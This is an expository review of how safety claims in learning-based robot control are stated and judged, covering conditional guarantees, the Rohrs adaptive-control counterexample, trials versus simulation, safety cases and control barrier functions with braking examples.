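# Reviewing safety claims in learning-based robotics: conditional guarantees, physical trials and simulation

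## What a safety guarantee for a learning robot says

Learning-based robot control uses machine learning to produce a robot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. An engineer who builds a conventional controller writes equations for how the robot moves and derives the commands from them. Learning-based control replaces some of that work with data from recordings of the robot, demonstrations by a person, or a very large number of attempts in simulation. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the field as combining two traditions. Control theory starts from a model of the robot and proves properties of it under known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, adapts well to new settings but usually gives up formal guarantees.

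Papers on learning-based robotics commonly base safety claims on a theorem, on experiments in which little went wrong, or on both. Anyone judging such a paper, especially a peer reviewer, needs to understand what each kind of evidence supports, which requires a few technical terms.

### States, constraints and safe sets

Picture a wheeled robot driving towards a wall. Its state, $x$, is the collection of numbers that suffices to predict what it does next, here its distance from the wall and its speed. The control input, $u$, is whatever the controller can set afresh at each control cycle, here how hard the robot accelerates or brakes. The dynamics are the rule that takes the robot from one cycle to the next:

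$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

The subscript $k$ counts control cycles and $w$ is a disturbance. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) uses the disturbance to cover everything the model cannot predict, including wind, worn motors and errors in the model itself. A policy is the rule that picks an input for each state. In a learning robot it is often a neural network.

A constraint is a condition that the robot must meet. Authors usually write it as a function that must not rise above zero:

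$$g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$$

If the robot has to stay at least 10 cm from the wall, $g$ is 0.1 minus its distance in metres.

A robot can meet the constraint now and still be unsafe. Suppose its brakes can slow it by at most 2 metres per second each second. At 3 metres per second, it needs at least 2.25 metres to stop. If the wall is 2 metres ahead, the robot has not yet violated the constraint, but no controller can prevent a collision. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that looks harmless now can make a later failure unavoidable.

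A safe set is a set of acceptable states that excludes these doomed states, and a paper that gives a safety guarantee claims that its controller keeps the robot inside the set. For the robot and the wall, the set contains the states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance plus 10 cm. The claim relies on the set being forward invariant. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines a set as forward invariant under a given policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it at all later steps. To prove this, it is enough to show that from any state in the set the next state is also in the set, because the same argument then applies at every later step.

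The size of the safe set also matters, because a proof about a set that is too small can be correct but almost useless. Hsu and colleagues point out that in a static environment, the states in which a robot stands still, clear of all obstacles, form a valid safe set, since the robot can stay there by never moving.

Many papers prove safety for a filter placed after the neural network policy, rather than for the network itself. The filter uses the dynamics model $f$ to predict what each proposed action would do. If the robot would remain in the safe set, the action passes through unchanged; if not, the filter typically substitutes the closest action that keeps the robot inside. Some filters make this check with a barrier function, a function of the state that stays non-negative on the safe set, and others look for a backup manoeuvre such as braking to a halt. One proof about the filter then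 covers any policy, however badly trained, but it depends heavily on the accuracy of $f$ and on the motors doing what the filter commands.

### Three strengths of claim

"Safe" can mean quite different things in two papers that use the same symbols. Brunke and colleagues rank safety claims in three levels, with Level III the strongest.

At Level III the robot satisfies every constraint at every time step. If it touches the 10 cm margin even once, the proof contains an error, one of its assumptions was false during that run, or the robot was running a different controller from the one in the proof. The run alone is not enough to identify which of these happened.

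A Level II claim allows a violation with probability at most δ, a small number. Hsu and colleagues stress that when δ is above zero, a catastrophic failure can happen even if every modelling assumption holds. One failure therefore doesn't refute the claim, though it may be strong evidence against it. If the claim is that at most one run in a thousand goes wrong, the chance of a failure in the first ten independent runs is at most about 1 in 100, so a reader who sees one has good reason to doubt the claim. If δ were 0.2, the same failure would not be surprising.

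A reader also has to check whether the probability applies to each time step or to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues state their Level II condition per step, whereas the main version in Hsu and colleagues covers the whole run. A robot that runs for 20 seconds at 50 control cycles a second goes through 1,000 steps. If δ is 0.001 per run, at least 99.9% of runs have no violation, but if δ is 0.001 per step and violations are independent, that share could fall to about 37%. The per-step condition could even hold if every run had one violation, as long as its timing varied enough between runs.

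Level I claims are weaker still. The method either encourages the robot to respect the constraints, for instance by penalizing violations, or bounds the violations only on average, as in the expected-cost constraints common in reinforcement learning. A single run cannot refute a bound on an average. A bound of 0.1 collisions per run, for example, permits an average of one collision in ten runs, and a collision that scratches the paint counts the same as one that destroys the robot unless the two are assigned different costs.

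How strong a guarantee needs to be depends on the robot. Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic claim reasonable for a vacuum cleaner but problematic for a car, because the events that matter most on a road are so rare that a statistical assessment can miss them. A single paper can also give different levels of guarantee for different constraints. Typically, according to Brunke and colleagues, the limits on the motors are hard constraints, while the limits on the robot's position may be soft. The phrase "guaranteed constraint satisfaction" in an abstract may then apply only to the motors.

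### If A, then S

Every such theorem, whatever its level, has the form "if A, then S", where A is a list of assumptions and S is the safety property. This is called a conditional guarantee. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate a guarantee about a model, which mathematics can establish, from a guarantee about a machine at work in its surroundings, which is an empirical matter. The guarantee about the model carries over to the machine if the assumptions hold there. For the robot and the wall, A might be that the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second each second, that the distance sensor is accurate to a centimetre, and that the wall stays where it is.

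According to Hsu and colleagues, a safety guarantee sets out conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures. They are answering some critics' objection that guarantees promise an absolute safety nobody can deliver. Engineers of self-driving cars call the corresponding set of conditions the operational design domain, which may include the kind of road, the area and the time of day. The answer is fair, but it means the safety claim depends on whether the conditions hold. When they don't, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, and the robot may still avoid failure through luck or a generous margin.

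A correct theorem can fail to protect a robot in three ways. The simplest is that assumption A is false for that robot. The available braking force, for example, is not constant. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, explain that motor torque scales with battery voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. A safe set based on a braking limit measured with a fresh battery may therefore be too large an hour later.

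Readers often cannot check whether an assumption holds because the paper does not state it. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Of the labels they attached to the assumptions, 54% concerned the model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, though these systems often use them. The survey covers physical systems under computer control in general, not only robots, and some papers include timing or perception in the model without naming it, so the low counts don't necessarily mean that researchers ignored these matters.

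*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a project whose researchers proved that a ground robot would keep its distance from fixed and moving obstacles, then added monitors that compare the verified model with the real world while the robot runs. Such a monitor detects a false assumption, but it may not do so early enough to stop the robot.

Even when a theorem holds in full on the robot, S can be weaker than the safety the reader has in mind, and harm outside the theorem's scope does not count against it, even at Level III. The proof about the wall does not cover a person who steps in front of the robot. Many claims cover only certain starting states. Li and colleagues found that safety and robustness guarantees were often tied to a declared starting region, and they warn that users may assume global properties nobody has shown. Other claims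 hold only for a fixed number of steps, or only at the instants when the controller acts. Hsu and colleagues therefore caution that anyone reasoning in discrete time must make sure the robot is also safe between those instants.

Finally, the program on the robot may differ from the controller in the theorem. Many proofs treat time as continuous, as if the controller reacted at every instant, but software acts at intervals. At 50 cycles a second and 3 metres per second, the wheeled robot travels 6 cm between decisions. If a busy computer stretches one cycle to a tenth of a second, the robot travels 30 cm, three times its permitted margin.

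*Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) examines how programmers handle this in practice, using the code of 184 controllers from 141 public repositories built on ROS, the most widely used software framework for robots. The controllers that work without a model of the robot, such as the common PID type, contained no explicit method for converting continuous equations into discrete steps. Twenty-one controllers were predictive, meaning that they solve an optimisation problem while the robot is moving, and the researchers found only one implementation that limited how long the solver could take. Code can also contain branches that the equations lack. One controller printed in the paper returns a command of zero whenever the error signal is not a valid number. This is a sensible precaution in many programs, but if the command is a braking force, the robot will not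 brake.

Testing rarely closes this gap. Chur and colleagues found some sign of tests in 90 of the 141 repositories, mostly files for launching a simulator. They found no automated test of a controller's output over time and no systematic check that the theoretical guarantees still hold in the code. It is unclear how far these findings apply to papers on learned control, because the sample is open-source code in general, some of it hobby-sized, and only one of the 184 controllers used reinforcement learning. Authors who have proved a theorem may well take more care, but it would be odd to assume so without checking.

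### Trials and simulation

Experiments support a different kind of claim, called empirical robustness, which is safe behaviour observed over a finite set of trials, including trials in which the experimenters pushed the robot, changed its load or altered the floor. A physical trial is one run of the controller on a real robot. It needs no assumptions about brakes or timing, because it uses the real brakes and the real program, so it tests parts of the system that a theorem can only make assumptions about. But a trial covers only the conditions that occurred, and extending its result to others requires an argument about how those conditions relate to the ones the robot will meet later.

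Because physical trials are slow and break things, researchers run many more in simulation. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the physical robot, but some papers use the term differently. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) applies it to the difference in dynamics between the simulator and the world. Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the environments and "performance gap" for the difference in how well the same policy does in each. The distinction is useful because a robust policy can do equally well in both environments even when the simulator is inaccurate, while another policy may score highly in simulation only because it exploits the simulator's errors.

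A small performance gap, though, gives only limited assurance of safety. Aljalbout and colleagues measure the gap as a difference in expected reward, and two environments can yield nearly the same average reward even when rare collisions occur in only one of them. The definition of success can also mislead. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that inserts a part to the right depth, which the simulator records as a success, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

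### What peer review decides

Before a conference or journal publishes a paper, it asks a few specialists whether to accept it. The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) is a selective venue for this kind of work. In CoRL's *instruction for reviewers*, its organisers ask whether a submission matters to learning on physical robots, how new and significant it is, and whether the experiments or analysis objectively establish its claims. They rank evaluation on real hardware as the strongest evidence and ask reviewers to be sceptical of strong real-world claims that rest on simulation alone. CoRL may reject a paper before its authors have a chance to reply if no reviewer or area chair rates it at least a weak accept, according to its *instruction for reviews*.

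Reviewers work mainly from text. The main paper runs to eight pages at most, according to CoRL's *instruction for authors* (2026), and reviewers need not read the appendix, where long proofs and full lists of assumptions tend to go. A careful reviewer can check from the text whether S follows from A, if the proof is included, and whether S is as strong as the abstract makes it sound. It is harder to check whether A is true of the robot, because the reviewer can ask for measurements, of braking force or sensor error for example, but has to take the reported numbers on trust.

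Reviewers rarely rerun a paper's experiments, because few have the time to build the software and fewer still have the same robot. So they can seldom tell whether the program that ran was the controller in the theorem, even when the authors release their code, and they cannot see any trials the authors left out.

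## Four views on what should establish a safety claim

Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether a robotics paper has shown anything about safety, often because they differ on what should count as evidence. Some researchers ask first for a proof, others for trials on a physical robot, and others for a measured failure rate. Safety engineers in industry tend to ask for a written argument that covers the robot and its workplace together. Few people hold any of these views strictly, but most reviews rely mainly on one of them.

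### Proof first

The case for proof is that it covers every state in a set, including those that no trial has tested. The state of a six-jointed arm consists of 12 numbers, a position and a speed for each joint. Testing every combination of ten values for each number would take 10¹² runs, or about 1.9 million years at one run a minute, and would still leave gaps between the tested values. Even a million successful runs therefore cannot prove that a set is forward invariant.

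A theorem also lists the assumptions under which it holds. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees for a learning robot can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. Supporters of proof regard this as an advantage over a video of twenty good runs, which comes with no such list. Anyone who wants to use the robot knows what to check, and an engineer can work down the list after an accident.

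A tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues reviews ten years of work in learning-based control and shows how much each guarantee depends on what the researcher knew beforehand. For each family of methods, it lists the prior knowledge needed, how the methods quantify their errors, and examples of the guarantees that can result. Five of the families appear below in simplified form.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | How the error is quantified | Guarantee that can result |
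|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to data | A linear structure, or a fixed list of nonlinear terms | Bounds on the fitted coefficients | Constraints hold for every model within the bounds, or with a stated probability |
| Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction | A prior guess at the dynamics, how smooth they are, and a noise model | Probabilistic bounds on the predictions | Constraints hold with a stated probability, or in the worst case within a confidence region |
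| Neural network model of the dynamics | The network's architecture and, optionally, physical structure or a limit on how sharply its output can change | Bounds derived from that limit, or approximate uncertainty estimates | Stability |
| Policy trained to imitate a controller that plans ahead | The controller to imitate | The gap between the policy and that controller | Constraints hold despite the gap, thanks to safety margins or a correction of the output |
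| Model-free reinforcement learning | A reward and a definition of states and actions, with no knowledge of the dynamics | No explicit error model | None intrinsic |

The last row covers many of the most impressive recent robots. "None intrinsic" means that any guarantee has to come from something added to the policy, such as a safety filter, which brings its own assumptions. It does not mean that the policy is unsafe.

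The wheeled robot that brakes in front of a wall shows how a designer can derive a guarantee from an assumption and data. Suppose the designer assumes that the braking force is constant, fits it from recorded data, and finds a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, with an error of at most 0.1. The controller has to plan with the lowest value, 1.9, to be safe across the whole range. The stopping distance from 3 metres per second then grows from 2.25 to 2.37 metres, and the safe set shrinks slightly. The guarantee holds if the true deceleration is between 1.9 and 2.1.

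But the range depends on the assumption that one constant describes the brakes, which is false when the battery is draining. Similarly, Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, which fits a probability distribution over the coefficients, gives overconfident bounds if the researcher has picked the wrong terms for the model. A small error bar is weak evidence that the model's structure is right, because the method assumes that structure when computing the error bar.

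A reviewer who puts proof first looks for a complete list of assumptions, a correct derivation, a source for every numerical bound, and an abstract that claims no more than the theorem. Experiments matter less to this reviewer, though they may expose a mistake. A paper with a sound theorem and a modest simulation can establish its claim if the claim stays conditional on the assumptions.

The obvious objection is that researchers choose their assumptions, sometimes because the proof fails without them. Such an assumption may be false of every machine ever built. Control theory has a well-documented example, which remains the best historical argument for testing a physical robot before believing a proof.

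### The Rohrs counterexample

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to the autopilots of the 1950s. Fast aircraft flew in such varied conditions that a controller with fixed settings could handle only a small part of them. An early method, the MIT rule, moved each setting in the direction that reduced the error, but it could make the system unstable when adjustment lagged too far behind measurement.

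Over the next two decades researchers replaced it with rules derived from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity. If the designer can show that this quantity never rises, the system's state cannot grow without bound. By the end of the 1970s several groups had proved global asymptotic stability, meaning that the error would shrink to zero from any starting point.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found that all of these proofs required the designer to know the relative degree of the plant (the system under control). The relative degree is the number of times the output must be differentiated before the input appears directly. A plant with a single lag between command and output has relative degree one. Real plants have further small lags in their motors, sensors and structure,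 and each increases the relative degree. Rohrs and colleagues called the assumption very restrictive because models of physical systems become very inaccurate at high frequencies, where these lags matter.

Their example is small enough to follow in full. The plant is

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

In this notation each factor describes how one part of the plant responds to signals of different frequencies. The designer knows about the first factor, which takes about a second to respond. The second stands for the dynamics that the designer left out. It responds about fifteen times faster and passes slow signals almost unchanged, so ordinary operation would give little hint of it. The controller has two adjustable settings, $k_r$ and $k_y$:

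$$u = k_r r + k_y y, \qquad \dot k_r = -e\,r, \qquad \dot k_y = -e\,y$$

Here $r$ is the command, $y$ is the plant's output, and $e$ is the difference between $y$ and the output of an ideal model that the plant should imitate. A dot marks a rate of change, so both settings keep changing as long as there is an error.

In one simulation, Rohrs and colleagues added an oscillation to a small constant command. The oscillation was at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's output lags by exactly half a cycle, so a correction pushes the wrong way. The settings grew steadily, and the system was violently unstable within 20 seconds. They saw no instability with a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second.

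Another simulation is more worrying for anyone who relies on short tests. The command was constant, and the only disturbance was a modest oscillation in the measured output at 8 radians per second, an apparently harmless frequency. The output seemed to settle into a small, regular ripple, but $k_y$ kept drifting, and after several hundred seconds the system became unstable.

The drift follows from the update rule. The disturbance puts an oscillation of the same frequency into both the error and the measured output, and the rule multiplies the two and adds up the result over time:

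$$\int (b + c\sin\omega t)\,a\sin(\omega t+\varphi)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\,ac\,t\cos\varphi + \text{constant and periodic terms}$$

The first term on the right grows for as long as the disturbance lasts. This would do little harm in the designer's model, which has only the first factor and stays stable for every fixed negative value of $k_y$. With the second factor included, a standard stability calculation gives a limit of about −17, and the drift eventually carries $k_y$ past it. According to Rohrs and colleagues, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving that disturbance makes the failure take four times as long but does not prevent it.

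The scope of the result was contentious from the start. In an earlier version under the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the algorithms could not be used for practical adaptive control, because the physical system would eventually become unstable. By 1985 they had limited the conclusion to the algorithms as presented in the literature, and called for research into how working adaptive systems differed from the theoretical ones. They also recommended keeping a backup controller known to be stable ready, much as a safety filter does today. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms.

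Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, offered a different diagnosis in a commentary printed directly after the paper. A constant command carries enough information to determine one setting, but this controller adjusts two. A whole curve of combinations therefore fits the data equally well, and disturbances push the settings along it. If the command is a large enough slow oscillation, the data determine both settings and the problem disappears. For cases where such a command can't be guaranteed, Åström suggested monitoring the signal and either adding a probing motion or switching the adaptation off. Both accounts predict the drift, but they differ on how much of adaptive control it undermines.

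Theorists eventually repaired the proofs. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two broad approaches. Some researchers relied on sufficiently informative commands, as Åström had proposed, and others modified the adaptation rule. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, took the second approach and confined the settings to a preset range. They proved that every signal then stays bounded, whatever the command, for a class of omitted dynamics that includes the one in the counterexample. This is the proof-first view's best reply. A failure led researchers to one false assumption, and they replaced it with a weaker one. But this took about thirty years, and the new theorem still requires the user to know that the plant's omitted dynamics belong to the class.

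### Physical trials first

People who put physical trials first conclude from this history that a trial includes whatever the designer left out of the model. In the counterexample, a physical plant would have had the second factor even though the designer did not know about it.

The field's publication rules reflect this preference but allow exceptions. CoRL's instructions for 2026 rank real hardware as the strongest evidence and credible transfer from simulation to a real robot as the next best. They tell reviewers to apply the ranking "fairly rather than mechanically". Results from simulation alone can be acceptable if the simulator is realistic and the relevance to physical robots is clear, and theoretical contributions are welcome.

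The instructions include a borderline case, a reinforcement learning algorithm that works only in one simulator. CoRL regards this work as relevant to real robots if the simulator is CARLA, which models city driving in detail, but not if the algorithm runs only on the stylised running figures that are standard benchmarks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the previous year's call for papers, CoRL similarly encouraged authors to report real-robot experiments or give convincing evidence that their simulations transfer to real robots.

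The journal *IEEE Transactions on Robot Learning*, or T-RL, is somewhat firmer. According to IEEE RAS's *Information for Authors*, it expects applications in real hardware as well as simulation. The same page lists control algorithms with safety and reliability guarantees among the journal's topics and welcomes foundational mathematics. An author who submits a safety theorem should therefore expect a T-RL reviewer to ask for results on a physical robot.

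Neither venue sets a minimum number of runs. Their rules are guides for judging whether a learning method works, and were not written specifically for safety claims. A robot that opens 18 out of 20 doors may represent real progress, and hardware is the right place to show it. But trials of this kind are not enough on their own to support a claim that the robot never enters a forbidden state.

To accept a safety claim, a trials-first reviewer expects the controller in the paper to have run on the robot in the paper, under conditions at least as hard as the claim implies, and expects the paper to report every run. This reviewer will accept an incomplete theory if the experiments are demanding. If a paper has a complete theory but no robot experiments, the reviewer will usually recommend adding them and resubmitting.

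The counterexample also provides the best objection to this view. Its evidence came from mathematical analysis and simulation alone. With the slow disturbance, the failure takes several hundred seconds to develop, so the output would have looked settled in a one-minute test of a physical plant. Repeating the test ten times would not have revealed the failure, because each run would restart the drift.

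An experienced experimenter would reply that this describes a poor test. Good experimenters run the robot for as long as its users will, disturb it on purpose, and record internal quantities as well as the visible motion. A plot of $k_y$ would have shown the drift long before the output went wrong. That is fair, but the experimenter needs a reason to plot $k_y$ or to choose a disturbance at 8 radians per second, and such reasons usually come from theory. Without them, a trials-first reviewer relies on the authors' luck or imagination in choosing what to try.

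### A measured failure rate

Long runs and deliberate disturbances raise the question of which ones are fair. Researchers who define safety as a failure rate answer it inside the claim itself. They specify a test distribution $D$, the population of starting states, environments and disturbances from which they draw their trials, and claim that

$$\Pr_{c\sim D}(\text{a run under conditions } c \text{ fails}) \le \delta$$

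Researchers fix the length of each run and decide in advance what counts as a failure. In the slow-disturbance simulation, the controller would have a failure rate of zero over one-minute runs and 100% over fifteen-minute runs under the same disturbance. Both rates are correct, so a failure rate means little unless the paper also gives the run length.

This view is attractive because it matches how people judge other hazards. No machine is perfectly safe, and a warehouse manager choosing between two robots wants to know which hits the shelves less often. A failure rate allows this comparison without a model of either robot, even if one uses a neural network and the other a hand-written controller. It also includes faults that no theorem covers, such as a loose cable or a crashed program, in proportion to how often they occur.

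This is close to the probabilistic level in the ranking by Brunke and colleagues, but "safe with probability 0.99" can describe two different quantities, and the reader has to find out which one a paper reports. A Gaussian process calculates a probability from the recorded data and assumptions about noise and smoothness, whereas a failure rate comes from counting runs. The calculated figure can be badly wrong when the noise model is wrong. Counting runs avoids the need for a noise model, but the result applies only to the distribution from which the experimenters drew those runs.

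The resulting review standard is mostly about procedure. Authors should describe $D$ precisely enough for another laboratory to draw from it, and should draw trials at random, not pick them by hand. They should freeze the controller before the first counted run and count every run after that. The number of runs limits how small a $\delta$ the data can support. A demonstration under one severe disturbance might impress a trials-first reviewer, but it adds nothing to the estimate unless it was one of the randomly drawn trials.

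The usual objection is that the test distribution can differ from the conditions where the robot will work. Suppose a delivery robot fails in 0.1% of runs in bright aisles and 5% of runs in dark ones. If 1% of the test runs are in dark aisles, the measured failure rate is about 0.15%. A customer whose building is dark in 10% of its aisles will see a rate of about 0.59%, roughly four times as high, even though nobody made an error in the test.

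Defenders of the view reply that a stated distribution at least makes the difference visible. If a paper reports bright and dark aisles separately, the customer can weight the two rates by the building's own mix and arrive at 0.59% before buying the robot. The customer can't make this correction for a condition the tests never included, such as wet floors when all the trials took place on dry ones. Counting a scraped shelf and a broken leg alike as one failure also loses information about severity, though authors can avoid this by reporting a separate rate for each kind of harm.

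### The safety case

All of this assumes that somebody compares the customer's aisles with the tested ones, keeps the floors dry, and notices when either changes. In industry, identifiable people are responsible for this, and they usually use a safety case to record how they have done it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use and environment.

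A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. For a wheeled robot in a warehouse, the top claim might be that it will not hit a person hard enough to injure them. The smaller claims would be that the cameras detect a person at five metres in any lighting the building has, that the robot can stop within the distance left after a detection, and that technicians replace the battery before braking deceleration falls below 1.9 metres per second squared.

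A theorem about safe sets could support the claim about stopping. The theorem's assumption about the brakes is stated explicitly as the claim about the battery, and someone has to provide evidence for it. Physical trials might support the claim about the cameras, and maintenance records might support the claim about the battery.

People who favour this approach argue that safety is a property of a system in use, not of a controller alone. Research on learned control leaves out much of that system. Brunke and colleagues, for example, assume direct though possibly noisy measurements of the robot's state and do not cover perception, planning or the interaction of several robots. Schoellig and colleagues list tighter coupling of perception, state estimation, learning and control as an open problem. They also describe recent attempts to add everyday common sense to geometric constraints such as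 collision avoidance. A robot that carries a full cup over a laptop may satisfy every distance constraint and still risk spilling on it.

Three published documents show the approach in practice. One is UL 4600, which the standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It came out of work on self-driving vehicles but applies to autonomous products more generally. It requires the developer to produce a safety case and have it independently assessed, but leaves the choice of technology and test methods open.

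*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, deals with the learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. For a learned braking policy, the developer would have to derive the required stopping distance from the hazards in the warehouse during the early stages, before training began.

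ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, takes the more traditional approach of combining specific requirements with a risk assessment, and does not require a safety case. Its 2025 edition still treats safety as dependent on how the robot is used. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper, for example, can be dangerous at the same speed with a knife. One part of the standard covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it, and the other covers the complete application, including the tool on the arm, the workpiece and the surrounding space. The new edition also uses the term "collaborative application" where people used to say "collaborative robot".

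A reviewer with this outlook asks which claim in a wider argument the paper's result would support, which hazards it addresses, and what the rest of the system must do for the result to matter. Few papers answer these questions explicitly. This reviewer would not be satisfied with an abstract that uses the word "safe" without specifying from what, for whom and where, whatever theorem or experiment supported it.

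Critics object that people can write a persuasive argument for a dangerous system. An RAF Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and his 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. He put much of the blame on a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Writing the safety case had become paperwork to confirm that belief.

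Supporters accept the example and conclude that the assessor should be independent of the developer, look for reasons why each claim might be false, and revisit the argument when the robot's behavior in service does not match it. UL 4600 includes much of this. But the quality of the result then depends on the assessors' skill and independence, which are hard to measure. Safety cases also fit academic publishing poorly. A research group usually has no customer or deployment site, so it cannot write a safety case for a deployed system, and a reviewer would be unreasonable to demand one. The group can still state what its result would contribute to such a case and which conditions it leaves for others to establish.

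### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. Everyone in the proof-first camp accepts that a theorem can't make up for weak brakes, and experimenters welcome a proof as well. But some differences change the verdict on a paper.

- Who has to show that the assumptions are true. A proof-first reviewer can accept an unmeasured bound as a condition of the claim and leave the user to check it. Someone assembling a safety case cannot, because each condition needs evidence and a person responsible for it. On the first standard the adaptive control proofs of the 1970s were acceptable. On the second they would have stalled at the relative degree.

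- Whether the claim is about the equations or the program. A trial or a failure rate covers whatever software was running that day, and if that differs from the controller in the theorem, the evidence for one may not transfer to the other.

- What a series of runs without failure adds. It can serve as a check against mistakes in a proof, as the main evidence, or as data for an upper limit on $\delta$. These uses call for different experiments. Somebody looking for mistakes should pick the hardest cases by hand, which would spoil an estimate of the failure rate.

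- How much simulation can do. A simulation was enough for Rohrs and colleagues because one failure disproves a claim of stability for every plant with small omitted lags. Supporting a claim about a particular robot is harder, since the simulator has to be right about whatever might make that robot fail.

- How much of the world the claim includes. A claim that stops at the motor commands is easier to prove and to test than one that includes cameras, floors and staff, but the people near the robot are exposed to all of these.

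## Barrier functions: can the robot's motors do what the proof requires?

A safety filter can use a control barrier function to decide, at every instant, which motor commands are acceptable. The theorem behind this method is correct, but it assumes that the motors can always deliver an acceptable command. Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that robotics papers repeatedly leave this assumption unchecked, and that many of their experiments could not have revealed that it was false.

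### The barrier condition

The theorem uses a continuous-time model of the robot:

$$\dot x = F(x) + G(x)\,u, \qquad u \in U$$

$F(x)$ is the drift, or how the state changes when the input is zero, and $G(x)$ describes how the input alters that change. $U$ is the set of inputs the motors can deliver.

A barrier function $h(x)$ assigns a number to each state, and the claimed safe set $C$ contains the states where $h(x) \ge 0$. How fast $h$ rises or falls depends on the input:

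$$\dot h(x,u) = \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(F(x) + G(x)u\big)$$

Here $\nabla h$ is the gradient, which lists how steeply $h$ changes with each part of the state. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if

$$\max_{u\in U}\ \dot h(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)) \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in } C$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$, an increasing function that is zero at zero. A common choice is $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ with $\gamma>0$. The right-hand side limits how fast $h$ can fall. Deep inside the set, $h$ can fall quickly, but at the edge, where $h$ is zero, it cannot fall at all, so the robot cannot leave the set.

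Suppose $h$ meets this condition and its gradient is not zero anywhere on the edge. Then $C$ is forward invariant under any controller that always picks an input from $U$ satisfying the inequality, provided its commands do not jump when the state changes slightly. At each control cycle, a filter usually solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest such input to the policy's proposal. If the motor limits are linear, this problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

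Most of the work in such a proof is showing that, for every state $x$ in the claimed set $C$, at least one input in $U$ satisfies the inequality. $U$ should contain only inputs within the motors' real limits. Letting $U$ contain every number, however large, can make this step look easy, but the resulting controller may then call for forces that the robot can't produce.

Kim therefore separates candidate functions from valid ones. A candidate, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, is any differentiable function whose non-negative region contains only states that meet the constraint at that moment. It becomes a valid barrier function once someone shows that an allowed input exists at every state in that region. Writing "let $h$ be a control barrier function" and then applying the theorem skips this step.

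Kim shows the problem with skipping this step by stating a deliberately empty theorem: if some controller keeps the robot in $C$, then the robot stays in $C$ under that controller. The proof is one line long, and the result would cover even a robot that is touching a wall and moving into it, however fast. Schoellig and colleagues also introduce the barrier condition with the words "given a valid CBF". That is reasonable in a tutorial, but in a paper about a particular robot, most of what needs proving is that the function is valid.

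### Five metres per second towards a wall

Take a faster version of the wheeled robot. It drives towards a wall at 5 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{25}{10} = 2.5 \text{ m}$$

Let $p$ be the distance to the wall and take $h = p$ as the candidate. When the robot is 1 m away, $h$ is 1, so the state counts as safe. But if the robot is moving at 5 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s², it still hits the wall at $\sqrt{25 - 2\cdot5\cdot1}$, or about 3.9 m/s. The inequality doesn't constrain the braking command, because the derivative of $p$ is $-v$, where $v$ is the speed toward the wall. The command first appears in the second derivative, so the relative degree is two.

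A valid function has to include the speed. While the robot moves towards the wall, use

$$h = p - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

and use $h = p$ when it moves away. If the robot brakes with deceleration $b$, then $\dot h = -v + vb/a$. At full braking $b$ equals $a$ and $\dot h$ is zero, so the inequality holds at every state in the set. At 1 m and 5 m/s this function equals −1.5, which correctly places the robot outside the safe set.

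The proof holds only if the brakes can deliver the deceleration $a$ and respond at once. If 0.1 s passes between the decision to brake and the first braking force, the robot covers another 0.5 m at full speed and needs 3.0 m in all. If there is no delay but the brakes have lost 20% of their force, the robot decelerates at 4 m/s² and needs 3.1 m. In either case, a robot that decides to brake at the edge of the original safe set, 2.5 m from the wall, hits it at about 2.2 m/s. The designer can allow for both faults together by having the robot decide to brake 3.6 m from the wall, but this makes the safe set smaller.

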